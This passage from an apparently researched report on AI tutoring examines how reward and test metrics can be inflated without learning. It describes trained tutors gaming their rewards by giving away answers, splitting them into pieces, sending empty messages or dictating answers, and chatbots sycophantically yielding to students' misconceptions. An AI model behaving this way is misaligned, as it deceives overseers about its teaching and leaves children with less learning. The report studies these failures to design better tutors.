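| Engagement only | 25.8% | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.645 |
| Mixed reward | 32.6% | 0.524 | 0.606 | 0.317 |
| Mastery only | 1.9% | 0.319 | 0.328 | 0.105 |
| Mixed reward with enforced rules | 12.2% | 0.433 | 0.237 | 0.102 |

Surprisingly, the mixed tutor encouraged students more often than the tutor rewarded only for engagement. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that encouragement was a safe choice for the mixed tutor when the gain from teaching was small or uncertain. The scales of the rewards support this, because a single encouragement could earn more than a typical teaching step even though mastery had the larger weight. Encouragement raised engagement by up to 0.8, which the simulation multiplied by 3 and then by a weight of 0.3, giving a reward of up to 0.72. A typical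 teaching step raised mastery by about 0.01, which the simulation multiplied by 100 and then by a weight of 0.5, giving a reward of about 0.5.

This explains why the mixed tutor encouraged so much, but not why it encouraged more than the engagement-only tutor did. Chance in training may be part of the reason. When Olukola and Rahimi removed the demand rule from the fourth tutor, it sometimes repeated one action for 85% to 93% of a session. The action was encouragement in one run and a simple explanation or an example in others, apparently because that action had happened to earn a good reward early on.

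The software was also a contextual bandit, so it could not have credited encouragement with any learning that came later.

The index has a weakness, because it compares rewards on different scales. The mastery-only tutor's total of 47.5 matches its students' gains in mastery multiplied by 100. If the simulation had multiplied them by 300, the tutor could have taught in the same way and had an index of about 0.31, nearly the same as the mixed tutor's. The rule-breaking score does not depend on the total reward, and on that score the mixed tutor was almost as bad as the engagement-only one.

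The fourth tutor scored low partly because the software enforced the demand rule and then counted how often the tutor broke it. On the progress and balance rules, which nothing enforced, it did about as well as the mastery-only tutor. The two also taught about the same amount. On a scale from 0 to 1, an average student's mastery across all the concepts rose by 0.017 with the fourth tutor and 0.018 with the mastery-only tutor. It rose by 0.012 with the mixed tutor, though its difference from the fourth tutor could be due to chance.

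Leaving engagement out of the reward was about as effective as adding rules, at least for simulated students who never got bored and left. The tutor rewarded only for mastery had a different fault, because two-thirds of its actions were explanations and it seldom set exercises. A designer who worries that real children will leave could keep engagement in the reward and require a minimum amount of demanding work. That minimum would need testing with children, because a struggling child might need a hint or encouragement when the rule requires a challenge.

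A real chatbot could do many things that work like the empty encouragement. When one student in Tennessee asked Khanmigo for a joke, it told one and then suggested another quiz question. The joke seems harmless and may even have kept the student working. But if engineers trained a tutor to get as many messages from students as possible, it could tell more jokes whether or not they brought students back to the mathematics.

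### Usage targets and what companies are paid for

Many vendors already set weekly usage targets, such as 30 minutes, according to *From Heuristics to Analytics* by Qiu, Thomas and colleagues. Minutes are easy to record and to compare between programs, and middle-school students find it easier to set goals in minutes than in skills mastered.

But practice time and progress depend on different things. Qiu and colleagues used the records of 425 middle-school students to predict how long each would practise the next week and how many new skills each would master. Recent practice was the best predictor of practice time, while predictions of new skills depended more on the student's ability and the difficulty of the material. A tutor designed to increase practice time could therefore focus on maintaining a child's habit of logging in while doing little to set work at the right level.

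A weekly target, such as 30 minutes, is safer than a reward for every extra minute because the software gets no reward for keeping a child longer once she has reached it. Until then, a target can still reward minutes in which she learns nothing.

A company's business model can push in the same direction. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that charging by use and trying to retain users lead chatbot makers to favour pleasant, easy conversations, even when users would be better off with fewer of them. Their argument concerns chatbots in general, especially those that give personal advice, and they did not measure how these incentives affect tutors. Under a school licence with a flat yearly fee, by contrast, an extra hour of chat earns the vendor nothing and adds to its computing costs. But the vendor still needs the school to renew, and high usage figures are an easy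 way to persuade it.

Contracts could make the incentive stronger or weaker. Holt raises the possibility of schools paying only for the time students spend in a program. This would protect schools from paying for unused software, but it would also give the vendor a direct reason to prolong each session. Raymond Pierce, who heads an American education foundation, would rather have schools pay only for growth in achievement. That would remove the reward for time spent without learning, but the vendor's income would then depend on whichever test measured the growth.

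Apps that children use at home can also encourage them to return with streaks, which count consecutive days of use, and with reminder notifications. US regulators proposed requiring a parent's consent for some of these practices but dropped the idea. Such features could help a child learn by spreading her practice over more days. But a child can keep a 40-day streak going with one easy sum, and the app will record the same return visit as if she had worked through something hard.

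A vendor cannot tell from usage figures alone which of these is happening, but it could find out with an experiment. It would turn streaks on for a random half of its students and, a month later, give everyone the same test without the app. It would also have to test the children who had stopped using the app, since a feature that drove the weakest students away could otherwise appear to raise the average score.

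## Mastery marks and test scores as the goal

A mastery mark or a test score is a better goal for a tutor than minutes of use, because a child has to answer questions correctly to earn it. But a tutor can still raise scores more than it raises learning.

### How scores can outrun learning

Suppose a school judges a fractions tutor by a ten-question test. If every question asks for the sum of two fractions, a girl can get full marks by following a routine. The school can't tell from her score whether she knows that 5/6 is close to 1, or can recognise a word problem that calls for adding fractions. If she takes the test straight after practising, the routine will be fresh in her mind, but she may have forgotten it a week later. And if the tutor has already set her the same sums, she may just remember the answers.

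A tutor can also raise the score by neglecting whatever the test leaves out. Suppose a course spends two hours on each of ten skills, and the test covers only four of them. A tutor rewarded only for the score would do best to spend five hours on each of those four and none on the other six. The score would rise, and it wouldn't reflect the loss of teaching in the other six skills. Teachers under pressure sometimes do this knowingly, but software trained on the score can learn to do it without anyone having chosen it.

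### Who writes the test

Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, combined 50 controlled evaluations of tutors that help students during a problem as well as after it. The evaluations all predate today's chatbots. Students with a tutor outscored conventional classes in 46 of the 50, and the median gain was 0.66 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 75th. The size of the gain depended more on the kind of test than on any other feature they examined. They classed tests as "local" (developed for the course or the study) or "standardised" (commercial, state or district tests).

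| Kind of test | Evaluations | Average gain | A student at the 50th percentile would move to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 38 | 0.73 SD | 77th |
| Both | 3 | 0.45 SD | 67th |
| Standardised | 9 | 0.13 SD | 55th |

The evaluations in the top and bottom rows differ in other ways too. Those with standardised tests were mostly large studies of school mathematics, while many of those with local tests were small and involved college students. Three evaluations of Cognitive Tutor programs avoid this problem by using both kinds of test. In Pittsburgh high schools, an early version raised scores by 0.99 SD on local tests and 0.36 SD on standardised ones. Two later evaluations found gains of 0.71 SD on local tests and 0.18 SD on standardised ones in seventh grade, and 0.28 and 0.13 SD in eighth.

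The gap helps explain why reviewers disagreed about Cognitive Tutor for years. According to Kulik and Fletcher, the early, favourable reviews relied entirely on local tests, while the later, unfavourable ones relied entirely on standardised tests.

Kulik and Fletcher think that local tests show larger gains mostly because they match what the tutors teach. The Cognitive Tutor programs taught students to solve problems, and the local tests asked them to do so, while the standardised tests used multiple-choice questions. On this view, the tutors taught what they were meant to teach and did no harm to other skills. Another explanation is that a tutor's developers or supporters often write the local tests, and can unintentionally favour the tutor's wording and types of problem. Kulik and Fletcher excluded evaluations whose tests reused questions from the teaching materials, so the gap should not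 come from students remembering answers. Their data cannot separate the two explanations further. Either way, a large gain on a local test is weak evidence that a child will do better on a test that someone else sets.

The headline figure of 0.66 SD is also too high for children. The average gain was 0.75 SD for college students and other adults, but 0.44 SD for elementary and high school students. The average was 0.10 SD in the eight evaluations of school mathematics that used only standardised tests.

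Researchers have used the same kind of evidence to compare software with human tutors. VanLehn's 2011 review put human tutoring at 0.79 SD and software that helps with each step of a problem at 0.76 SD. Bloom's earlier estimate of 2 SD had set the expectation for human tutoring. It came from two studies by his graduate students, in which the tutored students also followed a mastery-learning program. That program raised scores by 1.2 SD without tutors, so the tutors added only 0.8 SD.

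*Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* (VanLehn, 2011) contrasts this result with the common belief that tutoring works better the more finely the tutor responds to the student. It instead proposes an "interaction plateau", in which responding to each step works better than responding only to final answers, but responding in finer detail adds nothing.

Kulik and Fletcher even conclude that software now outperforms human tutors, because most reviews of human tutoring find gains of only about 0.4 SD. But they did not match the two sets of studies by type of test, and three-quarters of their own evaluations used only local tests. The comparison also covers only what the tests measured, so if a human tutor persuades a child that she can do mathematics, that isn't counted unless the child's score also rises.

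### The Cognitive Tutor Algebra trial

Kulik and Fletcher gave every evaluation equal weight, although the smallest had 24 students and the largest 9,840. Giving larger studies more weight lowered the average gain from 0.62 to 0.50 SD. Both figures use a slightly different formula for the effect. The largest evaluation was one year of a randomised trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I. John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published the full trial in 2014.

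*The Effect of an Intelligent Tutor on Performance on Specific Posttest Problems* (Sales, Prihar and colleagues) describes a RAND trial with nearly 20,000 students in 146 schools across seven states. The RAND team paired similar schools and randomly chose one from each pair to adopt an algebra course that combined the tutor with a textbook and classroom activities. The other school kept its usual algebra course. Students in both took a standardised multiple-choice test that the tutor's makers had not written. Each school took part for two years, with new students in the second.

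| | High schools | Middle schools |
|---|---|---|
| First year | Slightly negative, not significant | Close to zero, not significant |
| Second year | About 0.2 SD, significant | About 0.2 SD, not significant |

The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale* equates the second-year gain with moving a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. However, *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016), from the institute's own What Works Clearinghouse, gives the high-school trial the top rating for its design but lists neither year's result as statistically significant.

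The second-year students were new to the course, but their schools had already taught it once. Kulik and Fletcher therefore treated the first year as a weak implementation and included only the second in their main analysis. That is reasonable for judging what the course can achieve with practised teachers, but a school deciding whether to buy it would have to go through the first year too. Kulik and Fletcher's figures are −0.06 SD for the first year and 0.20 SD for the second, a simple average of 0.07 SD.

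Reich (2013) found that the website of Carnegie Learning, the program's publisher, announced "DOE/RAND Study Confirms Algebra Learning Doubles". The headline leaves out the first year's results. Even for the second year, it could be true only if students in ordinary algebra classes gain about 0.2 SD in a year.

Using the software's records, Israni, Sales and Pane (2018) found that students often left a section without mastering it, or worked through units out of order, and that this happened much more in the second year. A school that judged the program by how closely students followed the mastery rule would have concluded that the second year went worse than the first, although the test results were better. This does not show that skipping ahead helped students. Teachers may have moved students on to keep a class together, or because they could see who was stuck, and other changes between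 the years may explain the better scores.

A total score can also hide losses. Sales and colleagues estimated the course's effect on each of the test's 32 questions and found that it raised performance on some and lowered it on others. In the first year, the largest loss in middle schools was on a question about matching a linear equation to its graph. A student's chance of answering it correctly would have fallen from one in two to about one in three. High-school students lost ground that year on rearranging algebraic expressions. In the second year those losses disappeared, and some of the largest gains were on graphs of functions. The course would have looked better on a test with more questions about graphs and worse on one with more about expressions. However, such patterns are hard to confirm with only 32 questions.

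Sales and colleagues also looked for signs that a tutor had raised scores by drilling the tested material. They used a trial in Maine in which seventh graders who did homework on ASSISTments scored about 0.18 SD higher on a standardised test. If drilling explained the gain, it should have been largest on questions about the topics students had practised most, and it was not. This is mildly reassuring, but matching homework problems to test questions required considerable judgement, and errors in the matching could have hidden a real pattern.

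### The NUMI experiment

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) directly tested a mastery rule in the same Tennessee district as the Khanmigo trial. In March 2026, nearly 7,000 students in grades 6 to 8 spent one class period on NUMI, a mathematics practice website built for the experiment. The software randomly assigned each student one of two topics and gave them a video, an exercise and then a second, usually harder exercise on it.

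The software also randomly applied a mastery rule to half of the students, who had to watch at least a minute of the video and answer three questions in a row correctly before they could leave an exercise. The others could move on after trying one question. Separately, a random half of the students had an AI tutor, which could suggest a first step and, after a mistake, led them through the solution with short questions. Students without the tutor saw a written solution instead. About a week later, 6,327 of the students took a test with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on the topic they had not.

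The rule changed what students did in the first exercise a great deal, as the results for those without the AI tutor show:

| First exercise, no AI tutor | Free to move on | Mastery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Questions completed | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| Questions correct | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Minutes spent | 9.0 | 15.7 |
| Students with three right in a row | 29.6% | 58.3% |

The share of students who reached the mark nearly doubled, rising by 28.7 percentage points. A week later, the rule had made no clear difference. Students with neither the rule nor the AI tutor gave an average of 0.78 correct answers on the two practised questions and 0.67 on the two unpractised ones, so practice added about 0.11 of a correct answer. The rule changed that benefit by −0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. It could have increased the benefit by half, but it almost certainly did not double it.

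Part of the problem was time, since only 56% of students under the rule started the second exercise, compared with 78% of the others. But this cannot explain the whole result, because the rule did not clearly help with the first exercise either, even though students under it did almost twice as many questions there.

The mark still separated stronger students from weaker ones. Among students who had the rule but no AI tutor, 45% of those who reached three in a row could answer a question of the same kind a week later, compared with 26% of those who did not. But as Goodhart's law would predict, getting more students to reach the mark did not make them stronger.

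Luck probably accounts for some of the extra marks. A student with a 40% chance of getting each question right, who never improves, has a 14% chance of getting three in a row within five questions. The chance rises to 31% within ten questions and 56% within twenty, so she will eventually pass if she has to keep practising until she gets three in a row. Oreopoulos and colleagues also suggest that some students understood the material and then forgot it, or did not take the later test seriously. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

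The AI tutor had almost the reverse effect. It barely changed the share of students who reached three in a row, and under the rule it reduced the number of questions students completed in the first exercise by about three. But after a mistake, students with the AI tutor got their next attempt right 40% of the time, compared with 32% for students without it. They also took almost three minutes longer to get back to a right answer.

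A week later, among students under the mastery rule, 40.2% of those with the AI tutor correctly answered the question on the first exercise they had practised, compared with 37.0% of those without it. On the matching question from the other topic, both groups scored 34%, which suggests that the gain came from the practice. But if the AI tutor had no effect, a gap of 3 points or more in either direction would still occur by chance about one time in 15. The gain on the second exercise was only about 1 point. Among students not under the mastery rule, there was no sign that the AI tutor helped.

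The gain on the first exercise came entirely from topics the researchers classed as harder. This fits their idea that help matters most when students struggle, but students did better on the later questions about the "harder" topics than on those about the "easier" ones.

A company that compared versions of NUMI by mastery marks would have kept the rule and dropped the AI tutor, because the tutor slowed students down without increasing the number of marks. The later test results don't favor using the rule alone, and they offer some support for keeping the AI tutor alongside it.

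### What makes a test harder to inflate

Tests remain the best available check on learning, and only another test revealed the problem with NUMI's mastery rule. Minutes spent, messages sent and the tutor's own estimates are all easier to raise without learning, and students often misjudge how much they have learned. But some tests are much harder to inflate than others.

Delaying the test helps because a child can't rely on what is still fresh in her mind. Even a week's delay was enough to show that three right answers in a row are weak evidence of mastery. But some children will miss a later test, as about a tenth of NUMI's students did, and the results may come too late to help those who take it.

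Questions that require transfer are harder to answer with a memorised routine. NUMI's later questions were new to the students but generally of the same type as the ones they had practised, so even those results are weak evidence about transfer. A fractions test could instead have students work out whether the contents of two part-full jugs will fit into a third. But if the questions are too far from the lesson, even good teaching will produce no visible gain, a complaint Kulik and Fletcher make about some standardised tests.

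The child should also take the test with the tutor switched off, as students did in the Taipei trial's written exam. A score earned with hints available reflects both the child's knowledge and the software's help, so better hints can raise it even if the child learns less.

Finally, someone other than the tutor's makers should write the questions and keep them secret until the test. An independent test can still match what the course teaches. When the US Navy evaluated a tutor for its computer technicians, outside examiners used written and oral tests developed for that training. In two evaluations, the tutor's students scored 1.97 and 3.18 standard deviations higher than students from classroom courses that lasted about twice as long. The groups were small (40 and 24 adults), and Fletcher wrote or co-wrote both reports. The results are a poor guide to what children would gain, but they show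 that a tutor can produce large gains on tests its developers did not write.

None of these features protects skills that the test never covers. One remedy is to draw the tested skills at random each time. In the course with ten skills, a tutor that cannot predict which four will be tested has no reason to drop any of them. This works only for things a test can measure, so it would not protect a child's willingness to attempt a hard problem.

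Engineers who train a tutor to raise a test score need a different test to judge the result, even if the test questions were hidden from the tutor during the lesson. Kulik and Fletcher recommend that evaluators use both local and standardised tests where they can. If a tutor raises only the local score, the school can look at the questions and decide whether the students learned something the standardised test missed or only learned to answer that kind of question.

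## Training chatbot tutors to teach instead of giving answers

If a child types 1/2 + 1/3 into an ordinary chatbot, the chatbot will usually reply with 5/6 and a clear explanation. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) traces this tendency to two stages of training. Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text, much of which pairs questions with answers. They then adjust the model to produce replies that people rate highly. Raters usually judge one reply at a time, so a complete solution scores better than a question that helps only several messages later.

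*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) had a chatbot write the next reply at 150 moments when university students had got stuck on chemistry problems. Without a rule against giving answers, the chatbot gave the answer outright about half the time.

A tutor that refuses to give answers can also fail. If a girl writes 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3 and the tutor replies with 5/6, she has nothing left to work out. But if she has never heard of a common denominator, the tutor could ask her five questions in a row and she still wouldn't know what to do. In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this problem the assistance dilemma. Too much or too little help can impair learning, and the best amount depends on what the student already knows.

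### Instructions that withhold the answer

The simplest remedy is a guardrail, an instruction in the chatbot's prompt not to give solutions. When Ahtisham and colleagues added only that rule, the chatbot asked a follow-up question in all 150 cases. A longer prompt, which included a sequence of questions and advice on handling wrong answers, produced more varied replies.

In 1,260 real sessions in which chemistry students used the tutor with the longer prompt, each further turn that a student stayed stuck lowered the odds of a correct reply on the next turn by about 13%. If the chance of recovering started at 40%, three more turns would reduce it to about 31%. Questions helped most when a student first got stuck, and pointing out the error became relatively more useful later. After one of the tutor's scripted questions failed, students recovered 28% of the time when the tutor repeated the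 question and 40% of the time when it addressed their error.

The tutor did not choose between these replies at random, so the 12-point gap may overstate the benefit of addressing the error. A student who has made a definite mistake may be easier to help than one who has written "I don't know". The students were also much older than most users of a fractions tutor. Still, the result supports a guardrail that gives more help the longer a student is stuck. A fractions tutor could first ask the girl whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2. If that failed, it could point out that she had added the denominators, and then rewrite 1/2 as 3/6 and let her finish.

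The chemistry tutor's prompt already asked for "increasingly specific, targeted hints" after a wrong answer, but nothing outside the prompt enforced this. Software could count how many turns a student has been stuck and signal the chatbot when to give more help. A tutor can also keep helping without giving away the answer. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports that students learned the practised skills better when a chatbot stepped in after each error and guided them to the correct response, although practice took nearly twice as long.

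### Learning from examples

Developers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of good tutoring. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They generated tutoring dialogues, kept those that other language models judged acceptable, and trained the model to imitate them.

The fine-tuned tutor gave students the solution in 36% of dialogues, up from 29% before fine-tuning. It became somewhat better at locating students' mistakes but worse at mathematics, with its score falling from 86.8% to 79.5% on a standard set of school word problems and from 75.4% to 66.0% on harder ones. Better training examples might have produced a better tutor, but few good collections of tutoring dialogues are public.

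### TutorRL and the price of telling

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues mainly proposed letting the tutor learn by trial and error, a method now known as TutorRL. Doing this with children would take an enormous number of lessons, many of them bad, so a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B, played the student. For each problem, the software ran eight complete dialogues and scored each one. It then adjusted the tutor to make the replies in the higher-scoring dialogues more likely.

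After each dialogue, the simulated student tried the same problem several more times with the whole conversation still in view. If the tutor had stated the answer, the student could simply copy it. The reward therefore needed a penalty for dialogues that other language models judged unacceptable, either because the tutor gave away the answer or because its help was poor:

reward = s − λ(1 − a).

Here s is the share of the student's later attempts that are right, and a is 1 if every judgement is favourable and 0 otherwise. The designers choose λ, the size of the penalty.

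Suppose that telling the student the answer gives s = 0.90 and that guiding her gives s = 0.55. With a penalty of 0.25, telling earns 0.65 and guiding earns 0.55, so the tutor learns to tell. With a penalty of 0.75, telling earns only 0.15, and the tutor learns to guide. The results on 500 new problems show how much the penalty mattered:

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Dialogues in which the tutor gave the solution |
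|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Penalty of 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| Penalty of 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training tripled the rate at which the tutor gave solutions, and the student's success rate rose more than with any other setting. A developer judging by success rate alone would have chosen the tutor that did the most work for the student. Tutors with a low penalty also learned to give answers in pieces, for example by reducing a problem to "2+3=?".

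The penalty reduced such behaviour overall, but a penalty of 1.0 produced more handovers than one of 0.75. This was probably due to chance in training, so a developer would need several runs to choose a setting with confidence. Even the best setting only balances two flawed measures. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a better test of learning would come later and use a different problem.

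### EDUARDO and the hidden tutor

Macina and Sachan, who had both worked on TutorRL, changed the test in EDUARDO, a training method they published with Kapur in October 2026. In a fractions lesson, it would work roughly like this. The simulated student first tries 1/4 + 1/6 sixteen times without help, and the software records the share of right answers. The tutor then helps it with a different sum, 1/2 + 1/3. Afterwards, the software replaces the tutor's messages with "(hidden)", leaving only the student's own, and the student tries 1/4 + 1/6 another sixteen times.

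If the tutor had just said that 1/2 + 1/3 is 5/6, that message would have disappeared, and 5/6 would be the wrong answer to the new sum anyway. The student does better only if the conversation led it to write down something it can reuse, such as "make the bottoms the same first". The real problems were harder. One problem used to test the finished tutors was to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and its variant used 34,034 instead. Macina and colleagues had another language model write 8,671 such variants and kept only those whose answers the model could reproduce in a fresh attempt.

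If the student's success rate is p before the lesson and q after it, and q is higher, the gain is

gain = (q − p) / (1 − p).

A student whose success rate rises from 0.25 to 0.55 has improved by 0.30 out of a possible 0.75, so the gain is 0.4. A rise from 0.70 to 0.82 is also a gain of 0.4, so the tutor has as much reason to help with hard problems as with easy ones. If the success rate falls, the gain is just the new rate minus the old one, a negative number.

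A dialogue also has to pass two checks, and another language model votes three times on each. The first is for correctness, and a dialogue fails if the tutor makes a false statement, confirms a wrong step or never deals with a student's mistake. The second forbids giving away the solution, which includes naming the key method before the student has tried anything. A tutor that asks "what do you get when you factor out x?" still fails, because the question tells the student what to do. A dialogue that fails either check receives −0.2, however much the student gained.

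The reward also shrinks when the tutor writes too much. Each turn has a limit of 150 tokens (words or parts of words), with a separate limit for the tutor's private reasoning. If every message were twice the allowed length, a gain of 0.4 would produce a reward of only 0.2.

During development, some tutors still earned credit without teaching, even though their words were hidden. Some gave the student the answer to repeat, which put it in the part of the conversation that stayed visible. Others sent messages with no content and got credit for whatever the student worked out alone. The correctness gate now also rejects dialogues in which the tutor dictates words for the student to repeat or never engages with the problem.

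### What each part of the reward did

Macina and colleagues trained a small tutor with the full method and three more, each with one part of the method removed. They measured the simulated gain on new problems and used a scoring model to compare the tutors' replies with those of human teachers in recorded lessons.

| Version of the tutor | Simulated gain | Dialogues in which it gave the solution | Replies scored above the human teacher's |
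|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Same problem in the final test | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, and the student gained almost as much. Changing the test had removed the advantage of giving the answer but had not made it a disadvantage. Macina and colleagues conclude that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". The 13% in the third row is unreliable because more than a quarter of that tutor's messages reached the student empty, and an empty message cannot give away an answer.

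The comparison used one training run per version, so some of the differences may be due to chance. But the gap between 31% and 61% is large, and the explanation for it is plausible. The tutor trained with the gates still gave the solution in almost a third of dialogues. The largest tutor did so in 9%, the same as before its training.

The simulated gain is a poor measure of teaching. Before training, the small tutor sent empty messages 70% of the time because it ran out of space while reasoning, and the student still gained 0.10. Two older tutors that gave the solution in more than 80% of dialogues produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14. This suggests that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts, which remain visible during the final test. Macina and colleagues therefore base their claims about teaching quality on separate benchmarks.

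On one collection of recorded mathematics lessons, the scoring model rated the largest EDUARDO tutor's reply above the human teacher's 89% of the time, up from 82% before training. This was the highest rate of any system tested, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a second collection, the rate fell slightly after training, from 84% to 82%. These comparisons cover one reply in the middle of each lesson, and a high score does not show that a student would have learned more.

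On another benchmark, the tutors held whole conversations with a different simulated student. With a plain prompt, EDUARDO scored highest for supporting the student and for not helping too much. When the prompt included the benchmark's scoring criteria, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored higher than EDUARDO for demanding rigorous thinking and for not helping too much. A strong general model with detailed instructions can therefore match or beat a specially trained tutor on such measures. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave the solution in only 5% of dialogues on EDUARDO's own problems. EDUARDO still has the practical advantages of being open, needing no list of criteria and reasoning much more briefly before each reply.

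The rates at which tutors give away solutions can be compared only within a single study. Before any tutoring training, Qwen2.5-7B gave the solution in 29% of dialogues in the TutorRL study and 93% in the EDUARDO study, which used a different judge. In the EDUARDO study, TutorRL's tutor, which was trained from Qwen2.5-7B, gave the solution in 83% of dialogues.

### What one problem at a time leaves out

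EDUARDO's reward did not specify any teaching technique, so the changes in the tutor's behaviour show what the reward favoured. Macina and colleagues sorted the largest tutor's actions into 13 kinds. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9% of actions to 22%, and guiding questions from 23% to 41%. Explanations fell from 19% to 4%.

In one lesson, the student had to decide which of two number sequences was arithmetic, one that added 2 each time or one that doubled. The untrained tutor explained why the first was arithmetic and told the student which option to check. The EDUARDO tutor asked for the key difference between the sequences, and the student explained it.

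But the tutor also stopped assigning independent work. Good teachers gradually withdraw support, so that a child who needed three hints on Monday needs one on Wednesday and none on Friday. This may slow her down at first, and the benefit appears over several problems. Each training dialogue covered only one problem, so the tutor could never get enough reward for withdrawing support to make it worthwhile. Similarly, the simulated student described earlier never forgot anything, so a tutor had no reason to review old material.

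A longer training episode could correct this. The tutor might help with five problems and receive its reward only if the student then solves a sixth without help. Such episodes would take more computation, and the tutor would find it harder to learn which of its messages had helped. They would also require a student that carries what it has learned from one problem to the next.

Encouragement stayed at about 2% of the tutor's actions because the reward did not include it. *PEARL* (2026), another method for training tutors with simulated students, includes emotional support in its reward. That may produce a warmer tutor, but another language model has to rate the quality of the support.

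### A student that is not a child

EDUARDO learned everything about teaching from one student, Llama-3.1-8B, a frozen language model (one that training left unchanged). An advantage of this setup is that the student's mistakes were real failures to solve the problem, because Macina and colleagues did not ask it to pretend to be confused. The tutor also had no way to make the student easier to teach before the first test.

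The student still differs from a child in ways that matter for teaching. It has no memory beyond the conversation, so "learning" means only that the conversation so far makes a right answer more likely. It doesn't get tired, bored or embarrassed. Even without tutoring, it solved about 28% of the variants it tried, so on many problems it may have needed another attempt rather than a new idea.

The student's instructions also made it cooperative by stating that it would face a test, that the teacher knew more mathematics and that it was best to collaborate. In the Khanmigo trial, by contrast, about one message in eight was a minimal reply such as "idk" or a request for the answer. A tutor trained only with a cooperative student gets little practice responding to such messages.

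In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) tested whether language models can hold on to a misconception. They gave each model a wrong answer to defend, then one of three kinds of feedback. For example, a student might add the numerators and the denominators of 1/2 + 1/4 and get 2/6. Useful feedback would explain the need for a common denominator. Irrelevant feedback would correct a different mistake, such as confusing addition with multiplication. The third kind would say only that the answer was wrong. A child who makes this mistake should usually need the explanation about common denominators.

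Llama-3.1-8B, the model that played the student in both TutorRL and EDUARDO, corrected its answer 73% of the time after useful feedback, 68% after irrelevant feedback and 59% after being told only that its answer was wrong. For the largest model tested, the figures were 96%, 94% and 93%. More capable models were worse at playing a confused student because they could solve the problem again once anyone questioned their answer.

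Training with such a student does little to teach a tutor to find out why an answer is wrong, since almost any correction works. EDUARDO may have less of this problem because its student made its own mistakes instead of defending ones researchers supplied. But nobody has shown that teaching corrects those mistakes the way it corrects a child's.

Simulated students also differ from real ones in simpler ways. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared them with middle-school students in online mathematics lessons. They adapted TutorRL's instructions for the student and gave them to GPT-4.1, a much larger model. When the real student made an error, the simulated one made the same error only about 2% of the time. The rate rose to 19% when the model was given a summary of the real student's behaviour, including behaviour from later in the lesson.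 The highest achievable rate is unknown, because even another real child would often make a different mistake. But the simulated students also gave too many right answers and wrote too formally. For example, when one tutor asked whether a student was ready to enter an answer, the real student wrote "yes" and a simulated one wrote a full sentence with a dash in it.

Simulated pupils can show more knowledge than their instructions allow, and this problem can be worse in conversation than in a test with single questions. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied such failures in simulated pupils in grades 1, 3 and 5. The researchers retested a model at moments when it had failed in this way while playing a third grader in a subtraction lesson. It broke its instructions again 62% of the time when given only the teacher's last question, and 90% of the time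 when also given the preceding conversation. These figures do not measure how common such failures are, because the researchers chose lessons in which one had already occurred, but they suggest that developers should test simulated children in whole lessons.

Simulated students can be improved. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulated student needs explicit limits on what it knows and should apply a misconception wherever it is relevant. Do and colleagues trained a small model to change its answer mainly after useful feedback. On one set of arithmetic problems, the gap between its response to useful feedback and its average response to the other two kinds of feedback grew by 56 percentage points.

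*StudentSim* (2026) gives some evidence that training with a more realistic simulated student produces a better tutor. It trained one chess tutor with a simulator based on real learners' data and another with GPT-5.4 playing the student. Competitive players rated the first tutor's advice higher without knowing which tutor had written it. This was a small demonstration in chess, and it did not measure what anyone learned from the advice.

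Training with several different simulated students would also help. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* warns that a tutor trained with only one can learn shortcuts that don't work on anyone else. But many models share the same faults. All seven that Do and colleagues tested gave up their misconceptions too easily, so a tutor trained with all seven would still have learned to expect the same of children.

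### Tutors that agree too easily

A tutor that withholds the answer can still mislead a child by agreeing with her mistake. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. The same ratings that favour complete answers can encourage sycophancy, because people often prefer agreement to correction.

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* reports a test of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 252 misconceptions in six subjects. A scripted student stated a misconception, waited for the tutor's reply and then put pressure on it to agree. Both models gave way in about 14% of their next replies, but to different kinds of pressure:

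| What the student did | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Cited notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked for reassurance instead of correction | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Used advanced ideas that did not fit the lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |

The pleas and the appeals to a teacher matter most for young children, because they are unlikely to defend a mistake about fractions with university mathematics. A girl might well say that her teacher told her to add the bottom numbers of two fractions, perhaps because she misremembers a lesson on multiplying them. The tutor has to correct her without dismissing her or her teacher.

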